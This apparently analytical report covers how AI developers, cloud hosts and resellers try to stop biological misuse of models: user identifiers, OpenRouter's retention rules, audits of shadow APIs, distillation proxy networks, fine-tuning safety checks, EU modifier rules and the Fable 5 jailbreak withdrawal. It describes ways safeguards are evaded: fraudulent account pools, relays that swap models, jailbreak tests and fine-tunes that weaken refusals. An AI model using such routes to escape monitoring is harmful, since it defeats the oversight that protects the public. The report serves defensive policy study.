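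OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. Builders have a reason to use them, which OpenAI makes explicit for its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if a builder sends no identifiers, but may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, if the builder sends them. This should persuade a builder with many paying customers, but it matters less to one that doesn't expect to keep its account for long.

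Anthropic also lets customers include a user ID with each request but doesn't require it. Its *API Safeguards Tools* asks for hashed IDs, which let Anthropic locate violations more precisely. It also suggests that builders require sign-up, record an ID for each call, and warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. Bedrock customers can store prompts and answers in their own Amazon storage for review. Anthropic presents all of this as advice and doesn't describe a biology rule like OpenAI's.

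On Azure, at least in 2024, the identifier mainly helped the customer. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes how customers could send an ID in a "user" field. Microsoft's software would then score each user's behaviour and report those who seemed abusive to the customer, who decided what to do. Microsoft's own abuse monitoring was separate and covered the customer's Azure resource as a whole, so it could still face the pooled-account problem. The user scores were based on Azure's harmful-content categories, so they probably had the same gap on biology as Azure's filters.

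Aggregators can pass identifiers on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how the cloud company's aggregator, AI Gateway, translates one identifier into the field each developer uses. It does this even when another company hosts the model, as with Claude on Bedrock or an OpenAI model on Azure. If the first host fails and AI Gateway sends the request elsewhere, the identifier goes with it.

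That could help with the employee whose 60 questions ended up in three separate logs. If his company had used AI Gateway, all three logs could have contained the same identifier, and AWS, Google and Anthropic could have matched his requests without knowing his name. They would still have had to compare their logs, and Vercel doesn't explain what AWS or Google does with the identifier.

According to *User Tracking* by OpenRouter, another aggregator, when the company receiving a request requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one that incorporates the identifier supplied by the builder. If the builder didn't supply an identifier, all its users share a single identity, and one person's violation can affect the whole account. The shared identity still separates that builder's traffic from other builders' traffic.

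| Identifier | What the application sends | Required? | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety identifier | Hashed name or email, or a session ID | No | OpenAI can block the user, and so can the builder |
| Anthropic user ID | Hashed ID | No | Anthropic can target its response, and the builder can suspend the user |
| Azure "user" field, as of 2024 | An ID without sensitive personal data | Only for the report on abusive users | The customer |
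| AI Gateway safety identifier | Random or hashed ID, or a session ID | No | The company that serves the request, if it uses the identifier |
| OpenRouter "user" field | Any stable ID, which OpenRouter hashes | No | The company that serves the request, and the builder |

An identifier shows which requests came from the same account in an application. Colleagues can share an account, and one person can have several, so accounts don't always match individual people. The identifier also doesn't show whether someone is a vaccine scientist. To find out, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to ask the application's builder, which can answer only if it has verified its users and recorded which identifier belongs to each of them.

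A user's history also doesn't normally follow them to another application, because each builder creates its own identifiers. Two builders that hashed the same email address the same way would get the same string, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells builders which hashing method to use. Even within one application, OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over automatically between its APIs, so the builder has to send the same value each time.

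This all depends on the builder being honest, because the developer can't independently check that each string corresponds to one real user. Identifiers therefore work best when the builder wants help finding customers who misuse the model, and add little when the builder itself is dishonest.

### What OpenRouter checks and keeps

OpenRouter is large enough for its rules to matter. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of services that share access keys among customers, cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the text that language models processed worldwide in May 2026.

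OpenRouter requires little from people opening an account. Under the August 2026 version of its *Terms of Service*, users must be adults and may have to provide an email address or other contact details. They can buy as little as $5 of credit, by card or in cryptocurrency. The terms prohibit false identities and multiple accounts but don't mention checking identity documents. OpenRouter can ask customers for information to confirm that they are following a developer's rules, much as Anthropic and AWS can.

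OpenRouter reserves the right to screen prompts but accepts no general duty to do so. It scans every request for child sexual abuse material, including requests from customers with zero data retention, according to its data documentation. It describes no equivalent scan for biology, which leaves biological filtering to the developer or host. OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject for its public rankings. By default it stores the results without linking them to an account, so they could show a rise in virology prompts but not which accounts sent them.

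Under its terms, OpenRouter requires written approval before anyone deliberately tests a model's safeguards, and it warns that its own systems and the developers' will flag unauthorised attempts. It doesn't explain how its systems recognise these attempts. They would have to do so as requests arrive, because OpenRouter normally keeps prompts and answers only if the customer agrees. It does keep records such as the length of each request, but these wouldn't reveal a biological project.

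The main exception is what OpenRouter calls Safety Retention, which lets OpenRouter or the company running the model store text to prevent abuse. Google has required this since October 18, 2026 for its own models on its cloud, and may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days, according to OpenRouter. Customers can avoid services with Safety Retention by demanding strict zero retention. OpenRouter excludes Safety Retention by default for enterprise accounts that turn on zero retention, but allows it for individuals and small companies. Customers with a contract and a known business therefore get less monitoring, similar to how Google treats customers with master agreements.

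OpenRouter also sells access to Claude Fable 5, and tells customers that by using the model they consent to having their data retained. According to OpenRouter's page for the model, the versions hosted on Azure, Google Cloud and Bedrock work only with the customer's own key. That would largely solve the pooled-account problem between OpenRouter and the host, because the customer would have its own cloud account. But the page also advertises shared access through Google for customers in Europe, so it is unclear how strictly the restriction applies.

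The most restricted models, such as Mythos 5, are harder to get because Anthropic has to approve each customer. OpenRouter's terms contain no procedure for passing on Anthropic's approval of an individual biologist. Their "Restricted Models" category instead covers models that developers withhold from certain countries or organisations.

If a developer finds misuse, it can ask OpenRouter to suspend the customer, whose account OpenRouter can presumably identify from the hashed identity. The customer then has to settle the matter with the developer, with whom it may have no account. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* also makes the customer solely responsible for violations of the developer's terms. OpenRouter can therefore suspend customers, but it relies heavily on developers to detect biological misuse and on customers to prevent it.

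Some of OpenRouter's tools could also give builders a false sense of security. Organisations can register their users with OpenRouter and later mark one as inactive, but this doesn't block the user's requests. The builder still has to block them in its own software.

### Applications that know their users and applications that don't

An application that employers buy for their staff has much better information about who its users are. For example, in OpenRouter's enterprise accounts, an administrator creates each employee's access and decides which models that employee may use. If a developer reports a problem, the employer can trace it to a named person only if there is a record of the requests, and OpenRouter doesn't log prompts unless the administrator turns logging on.

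The search company DuckDuckGo, by contrast, doesn't store users' prompts in its chat service, Duck.ai. For two open-weight models hosted by a company called Tinfoil, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, it makes requests anonymous, and special hardware prevents Tinfoil from reading them. Nobody in that chain could search for patterns across a user's requests. Giving up that monitoring for privacy is probably reasonable here, because both models are far less capable than Fable. It would be much harder to justify for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

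Some intermediaries know who their customers are but don't keep their text. The cloud company DigitalOcean says it doesn't store what customers' AI agents send to or receive from other companies' models. When the model is OpenAI's, zero data retention also keeps customers' text out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. The application builder may then be the only party able to review past requests. OpenAI's *Your data* makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, which they can do well only if they keep records that OpenAI doesn't.

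### What audits of unofficial resellers found

OpenRouter and Vercel tell customers which companies serve their requests, but other resellers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies services it calls shadow APIs. These services claim to sell access to well-known models, use their own credentials, don't disclose where requests go, and operate in countries where the models' developers don't allow access. The definition excludes OpenRouter and Azure.

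The researchers started with 2,113 conference papers that had published code. They found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they identified 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished. A developer that wanted such sellers to check their users would often struggle to find out whom to ask.

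Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on each of three services, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like a small open-weight Chinese model. The method was right 96% of the time in a controlled test, so a few results could be wrong, but errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

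The researchers also sent the services harmful requests from two standard test sets, using several jailbreak methods. Another AI model scored how harmful and useful each answer was, from 0 to 1. With one method, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. With another method, one service's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, against 0.02 for the official version. Resale therefore didn't make answers consistently more dangerous. A lower score may also come from a weaker or badly configured model giving less useful answers, rather than from better safeguards.

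Resold models may also be worse at biology. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right, while three resold versions averaged about 37%. All three passed the fingerprint test for that model, so the cause may not have been the simple substitution of another model. Someone seeking expert help with a weapon could easily get much worse advice than they expected. But poor performance is an unreliable safeguard, since some resold models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked genuine on several tests.

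A later audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered newer models and a wider range of sellers. It tested 20 relays (services that forward requests to a model) that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It selected relays by price and ease of access, not by whether developers had authorised them, so the sample may include legitimate aggregators. It compared each relay's answers to factual questions with the official model's answers.

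Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, chance could plausibly explain that gap (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests on 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a warning. A developer that audited a reseller only once could therefore get a misleading result.

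Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that models process) than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays had added text or counted tokens differently. If the relays added text, the developer's classifier would be checking something different from what the user typed. The researchers found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, but four relays sent back instructions to use software tools that the researchers had disabled.

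Zhang and colleagues measured harmful answers in general, and Wu and colleagues used harmless requests, so neither audit focused on biological misuse. But their results suggest that a developer can't assume its safeguards reach everyone who thinks they are using its model. Anthropic's classifier can still check requests that a relay forwards to the real Claude. If the relay secretly sends requests to another model instead, Anthropic has no role, and the safeguards depend on that model and its host.

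### Proxy networks and stolen access

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers got around its ban on access from China by using proxy services that resell Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

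These networks reverse the pooled-account problem, since they can spread one customer's requests across many accounts. Anthropic still detected the campaigns, partly because they sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. It also used payment details, technical information about the requests, and reports from other companies. A person who needs a few dozen answers about a pathogen would leave far less evidence, and all of their requests could fit within the traffic of a single account, which averaged nearly 700 exchanges.

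Anthropic mentioned biological weapons only as a risk from the copied models, which might lack Claude's safeguards. Someone seeking help with a weapon could probably buy access through the proxy networks, which resell it on a large scale, but Anthropic didn't report that anyone had used the networks for biological work.

The report shows that companies can share warnings when they want to. Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators of these campaigns to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Companies could use the same channel to share warnings about a reseller linked to biological misuse. However, copying a model costs its developer money, so companies may have had a stronger commercial reason to share warnings about copying than they would about biological misuse.

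Developers can also check users' identities before giving them accounts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that some new users would have to provide a government ID and a live selfie, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Okta sells identity-management software, so it has an interest in publicising this problem. The checks should make it more expensive to run thousands of fraudulent accounts, but they identify only the person who opens the account. If that person resells access, Anthropic still doesn't know who is asking the questions.

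Stolen credentials have the same effect, except that the name on the account belongs to a victim. There is less public evidence of how often resellers use them. Wu and colleagues mention a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a program for connecting applications to many models, that could expose the keys it manages, but they did not test whether any of the 20 relays leaked or misused keys. Anthropic's report gives a count of fraudulent accounts but not how many, if any, used stolen keys. If a reseller used a stolen key, the victim would probably notice first, as in the earlier example of the bank.

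## Fine-tuned and open-weight models

Most of these arrangements leave the model as its developer trained it, but customers can also change it. For example, if the maker of the research application wants answers in the format laboratories use for their records, it could describe the format in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. It could instead have a host fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples, which changes the weights but keeps them on the host's computers. Or it could download an open-weight model, then train and run it on its own hardware.

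| What the application builder does | What the developer still controls | Who can run a filter that the builder can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a closed model | The weights, the trained refusals and often the classifier | The host |
| Fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service | Which models customers may tune, at least on its own service | The host |
| Uses an open-weight model on a cloud service | Only the licence terms | The host |
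| Runs downloaded weights on its own hardware | Only the licence terms | Nobody |

The last column matters because fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a developer trained into a model, according to research reported by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

Customers can't fine-tune most of the strongest closed models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini models for fine-tuning, and nothing newer. OpenAI scheduled two of these, o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model, to shut down on October 23, 2026.

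OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it excluded existing ones that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, so the company will still need to monitor them after fine-tuning ends.

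Microsoft sets its own timetable for fine-tuning OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing Azure customers, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on its Foundry blog. Three months later, it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model learns from graded answers, generally available to approved customers (Microsoft, 2026). Fine-tuning can therefore remain available on a partner's platform after the developer ends it on its own.

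AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, and no Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic's service terms include a clause on fine-tuning services that it "may offer", but the clause doesn't commit it to offering them for any particular model.

Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026. Google Cloud launched three Gemini 4 models that month without listing tuning among their features. Google may add it later, as it has with other Gemini models.

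None of these companies cites biological risk as the reason for its limits, and their reasons may be commercial. The limits still help, because customers can't train away the refusals of most of the closed models best able to assist with a weapon.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

Suppose the application builder has 500 examples of questions and well-formatted answers, and uploads them to a host.

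Microsoft checks a customer's training examples before fine-tuning starts. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes software that looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the examples contain harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Laboratory protocols would rarely fall into any of these four categories.

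OpenAI seems to screen training files too, but the evidence comes from customers' complaints. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users report an "unsafe training file" error and say OpenAI hasn't explained what triggers it. One complains that a data set can be accepted one month and blocked the next. It is therefore unclear whether the screening covers biology.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes no such check in its instructions for starting a job, and neither does AWS's main page on fine-tuning in Bedrock. Either company could still screen files without documenting it.

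After fine-tuning, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The closest to biological misuse is "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts (OpenAI's example is shoplifting). OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail in any category. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. An application builder could test formatting itself, but to test for biological misuse it would need restricted questions and someone qualified to grade the answers.

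Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and scores its answers in the same four categories it uses for training data. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have changed their own content filters, so the test is harder to weaken than Azure's ordinary filters. But the scores don't measure biological risk. If fine-tuning cut the share of dangerous biology questions the model refuses from 95% to 50% and changed nothing else, the four scores would stay about the same and the model would pass.

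Microsoft also keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". If a tuned model later gave someone dangerous help, Microsoft could confirm that the model had passed, but it couldn't look up how close the model had come to failing.

On Google's platform, evaluation is optional and the customer chooses what to measure. Google's sample code measures fluency. In reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, the customer writes the rules that grade the model's answers during training. The customer can then use the fine-tuned model immediately, "without any additional deployment steps", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). AWS doesn't mention an automatic safety check there, but the wording doesn't rule one out.

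| Step | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS (Bedrock) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a job | Recent users of the service, until January 6, 2027 | Depends on the model; GPT-5 requires approval | No special approval described | No special approval described |
| Screening of training data | Apparently, but criteria unclear | Four harm categories | None described | None described |
| Test of the tuned model | 13 harm categories | Four harm categories | Customer's own graders | Optional, with customer's own measures |
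| Approval to deploy | Automatic if it passes | Automatic if it passes | No separate step described | No separate step described |
| Biology named in these checks | No | No | No | No |

None of the four describes a person deciding whether a finished model may be deployed. Microsoft's approval for GPT-5 is the closest, but it happens before training, when there is no tuned model to test.

### Filters and monitoring after deployment

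Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to give harmful answers, but it doesn't change a classifier that runs outside the model, so the classifier can still block those answers. External filters and monitoring therefore matter more for a tuned model than for the original, and on a cloud service only the host can run them for every customer.

Microsoft applies its real-time filters and abuse monitoring to both base and tuned models. But it lists no biology category among its default filters, so both have the same gap, and tuned models may also have weaker refusals.

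OpenAI can't easily fill that gap. Microsoft doesn't share customers' training data, prompts or answers with OpenAI, and it makes each tuned model available only to the customer that made it. OpenAI therefore can't use this data to detect that a customer has trained one of its models to answer questions the model used to refuse.

Google may monitor the models customers can tune less closely than its newest ones. In November it placed Gemini 4 Neon, a general-purpose model, under its "Google Frontier Models" rules, so those rules now cover more than the cybersecurity versions. Google did not mention them when it announced tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the ordinary Gemini rules apply instead, Google may keep suspicious prompts sent to a tuned model, unless the customer has a master agreement.

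Since November 11, Google has let application builders and resellers attach an anonymised user identifier to Gemini requests, much as OpenAI's customers can. This helps when a tuned model serves many people.

Amazon lets some customers loosen the moderation of its own Nova models. Companies with an approved business use can adjust settings in four areas, including safety and security, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Some controls stay fixed, such as those that protect children and preserve privacy. It is unclear whether any fixed control covers biological weapons. AWS's *Responsible use*, which covers the first version of Nova, doesn't name them in its list of content that AWS tries to moderate, but it says the list is incomplete.

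A host could also test a tuned model before deployment, without reading any customer's prompts. It would ask the original and tuned models the same restricted biology questions and compare how often each refuses. Few fine-tuning teams at cloud companies are likely to have such questions, but the developer could supply them, much as Anthropic writes the classifiers that run on other companies' clouds. If the tuned model refused much less often, the host would apply a stricter filter or talk to the customer. The check would sometimes flag vaccine companies that tuned a model because it refused too much, so the host would need some way to verify such customers.

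The danger from fine-tuned closed models is probably modest for now. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far weaker than Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so even a version that never refuses would be less useful to someone planning a weapon. GPT-5 is more capable, which may be one reason to require approval.

### When the modifier becomes the provider in EU law

In EU law, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and, if the model is among the most capable, evaluate and reduce its risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version, and takes on these duties, if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. The Commission treats this threshold as an indicator of whether the model's capabilities or risks have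 changed significantly.

For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the calculation is:

- Threshold: 3×10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations
- Fine-tune: 10^21 operations
- Shortfall: 10^25 ÷ 10^21 = 10,000

A fine-tune that takes 10^21 operations would have to be 10,000 times larger to reach the threshold of 10^25, and it is already far larger than the application builder's fine-tune. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so on a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^21 operations would cover about 1.7 billion tokens. If the builder's 500 examples average 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them three times, it processes 1.5 million tokens, which takes about 9×10^17 operations. The threshold is about 11 million times higher. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so 500 is not unusually few.

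Customers usually don't know how much compute trained a closed model. If they can't estimate it either, and the EU classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. That is still more than three million times the compute used in the builder's job.

So almost nobody who fine-tunes a frontier model through a cloud service becomes its provider, which was the intention. Before the guidelines appeared, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to be in scope.

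### Is compute the right test?

A compute test is easy to apply. The modifier can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check that figure against the hardware bill. The test also doesn't require agreement on which questions to ask the model or how to score its answers.

It also spares companies that would struggle to fulfil the duties. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may be unable to identify and reduce risks if they know too little about the underlying model. A ten-person firm that taught a model to format laboratory records can't investigate what else the model learned before the firm bought access to it. A company that spends a third of a frontier training budget has in effect built a new model and can probably afford to evaluate it.

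The test works badly for safeguards because the compute used for a fine-tune is a poor measure of how much it changed the model's refusals. A fine-tune millions of times below the threshold could leave the model noticeably more willing to answer biology questions, while a much larger one on legal documents might not change how it handles them.

The threshold also rises with the original model's training compute, so it is highest for the models likely to be most capable. For a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26. A company could spend 5×10^25 operations modifying it, more than it took to train the model in the first example, and stay below the threshold.

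Measuring training compute also misses changes that involve no training. Williams and colleagues include "scaffolding", the software and tools built around a model, among the modifications that can raise risk. The research application's paper search might improve the model's answers on biology more than the formatting job does, even though it uses no training compute.

A behavioural test would address the first problem. A rule could require anyone whose changes substantially reduce a model's refusals of dangerous biology questions to restore them or add an equivalent filter. But the modifier wouldn't know until after training whether the rule applied, and would need the test questions, which developers have good reason to keep private. Such a rule would be easier to apply to a host, which can run one confidential test on every customer's model. The compute threshold is still a sensible way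 to find companies that have built something close to a new model, but it doesn't measure whether the biological safeguards still work.

### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, from an individual to a large corporation. They compare three approaches. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Governments could instead require the original developer to limit risky modifications. Or they could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without adding new regulation.

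The paper recommends that governments start with guidance and with duties on the original developer, then monitor the market and prepare targeted duties for modifiers that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Starting with the developer makes sense for biology because its decision about which models to open for tuning applies to every customer. But no developer can foresee every modification, and the paper warns that strict duties could make developers too restrictive. For example, a developer that feared liability might refuse all biology customers.

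These approaches are harder to apply when a cloud provider runs the fine-tuning. If a customer tunes GPT-4o on Azure, OpenAI is the original developer and the customer is the modifier. Microsoft is neither, yet it screens the data, tests the tuned model and decides whether it can run. A duty on OpenAI to limit modifications would work here only if OpenAI could bind Microsoft by contract, and a duty on the customer would fall on the company least able to test for biological risk.

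The original developer of an open-weight model has to act before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. After release, it can't withdraw the copies or stop anyone from fine-tuning them. Williams and colleagues note that releasing weights may increase the risk from modifications. Direct duties on modifiers would also be hardest to enforce for these models, because an individual can train a downloaded model without telling anyone.

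### Open-weight models on cloud platforms

Many customers don't run open-weight models themselves, because large ones need expensive hardware. They access the models through a cloud provider, which hosts them and has the same technical ability to filter and store traffic as with a closed model. The developer usually has no contract with the customer beyond the licence.

AWS monitors OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock less than OpenAI's other models. Its 30-day storage rule for flagged traffic exempts gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two "Safeguard" models, which OpenAI designed to check text against a written policy. AWS says it may still use automated abuse detection across Bedrock, but the exemption means that this rule provides no stored text from these models in which to look for patterns.

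AWS doesn't explain the exemption. A likely reason is that anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can download the same weights and run them privately. The gpt-oss models are also much weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so AWS has less misuse to worry about. Both reasons are fair for these models, but the second gets weaker as open models improve.

Cloud platforms now host considerably stronger open-weight models. On November 16, 2026, Google began running a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for its customers. Google's announcement covers the model's reasoning, coding and image abilities but mentions no special safety terms. Google doesn't list DeepSeek's models as "Advanced AI", so its default of not logging prompts should apply. A customer who switches from Claude Fable to DeepSeek on the same platform therefore seems to go from 30 days of compulsory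 storage to none.

Microsoft added DeepSeek V4 to Foundry in May 2026 and advertised it as coming with Foundry's monitoring. Customers deploy DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi 2.6, both open-weight Chinese models, from Microsoft's catalogue, but the models run on infrastructure from Fireworks AI, which specialises in serving open models. Microsoft promises Azure's security and compliance for these models, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether Microsoft or Fireworks would notice a series of suspicious biology questions.

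Microsoft's treatment of Grok 4.3, a closed model from xAI, suggests how it handles models it considers riskier. In its catalogue, Microsoft warns that Grok carries a higher safety and jailbreak risk than some other models it sells. It advises customers to read the warning and run their own evaluations before moving traffic to the model. This helps honest application builders but leaves the extra work to the customer.

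None of these three hosts describes a biology filter for open-weight models in its announcements, its abuse-detection rules or its list of default filters. One of them, or a smaller host, may run such a filter without publicising it. Fable has a biology classifier on Google Cloud because Anthropic built one and requires it, so its presence doesn't show that DeepSeek has one there. For an open-weight model, nobody builds or requires a classifier unless the host chooses to.

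### Tuning open models on someone else's cloud

Hosts also help customers modify open models. In March 2026, AWS added 12 more, including gpt-oss-120b and models from Alibaba's Qwen family, to its service for fine-tuning models without managing hardware (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). On Bedrock, customers can apply reinforcement fine-tuning to gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). Google has a similar service for models such as its own Gemma 4 (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

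Customers can also train an open model elsewhere and upload the result. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025) announced this for gpt-oss. AWS doesn't handle the training data in this case, so it can't screen the examples or know what the customer was trying to achieve. The only steps from a hosted fine-tuning job that it could still take are testing the uploaded model's refusals and filtering its answers.

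Some specialised models need a different kind of check, because a classifier that reads questions and answers is of little use when the input is a DNA sequence and the output is a set of numbers. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Until November 17, 2026, Google approved each cloud project before it could use the model. Now any Google Cloud project can deploy it without approval. That may well be the right decision, since the model is useful in studying disease and doesn't give advice about weapons. But for a more dangerous model of this kind, the main safeguard would be deciding who gets access.

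### Would a host's filter make a difference?

A cloud host's filter on an open-weight model would stop some of the least capable users, and would leave a record of the attempt if the host kept the text. Calling a cloud service takes a few minutes, while many people without expert training would struggle to set up a large model on rented servers. A well-funded group that was blocked could certainly download the weights and run the model itself.

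A second host without a filter is a bigger problem, because switching to it only requires opening another account. If just one cloud provider added a filter, the main effect would be to send its biology users to other hosts, including paying customers such as vaccine researchers. Each host therefore has a commercial reason to wait for the others. If the largest hosts all filtered the few strongest open models, users could still turn to smaller services or private hardware, though these are less convenient.

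To build the filter, a host could start with one of OpenAI's Safeguard models and a written biology policy, although it would need experts to write the policy and test the results. The harder task is probably deciding which open models are capable enough to justify a filter that also blocks some research. Anthropic makes that judgement for Fable and publishes its reasons. Neither Google nor Microsoft describes a similar arrangement with DeepSeek, so the host would have to evaluate DeepSeek's model itself or rely on someone else's evaluation.

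## Reporting and repairing a safeguard that fails

A biology filter can work at launch and fail a month later, when someone finds a wording that gets past it. Three duties then matter: testing the safeguard by deliberately attacking it, reporting the results to someone who can act on them, and correcting any failure by repairing the safeguard or withdrawing the model on every route through which customers reach it. An outside tester can test and report but can't correct a failure. On Bedrock, Anthropic can write a repair, but AWS operates the system that needs it.

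Outside groups now do a fair amount of the testing for safeguard failures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes tests of four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers got past those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers biological safeguards on 54 models, and puts the chance of Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards breaking within one attempt at 6.2%. Both publish results by model, not by the cloud or intermediary that serves it, so a good score for Fable doesn't show that every cloud is running the same version of its classifier.

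Reporting is less developed. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for some findings involving biological weapons.

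### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The best-documented safeguard failure on a model sold through several clouds happened in June 2026 and concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude and has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

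Only press reports describe how the US government found out. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a similar Semafor report, whose source was a person close to the White House. Amazon didn't confirm the details. Its spokesperson told Semafor that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government.

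The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined when officials asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused because he thought the finding was minor.

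The dispute was mainly over how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic later ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Sacks argued that any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

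The Commerce Department's directive, which Anthropic received on June 12, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should be able to establish users' nationality. Doing so would be even harder through intermediaries, because the host often sees only the application builder's account.

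The directive went to the developer, Anthropic, which asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock the same day. A government can therefore get a closed model removed from a cloud platform without writing to the host, as long as the host does what the developer asks.

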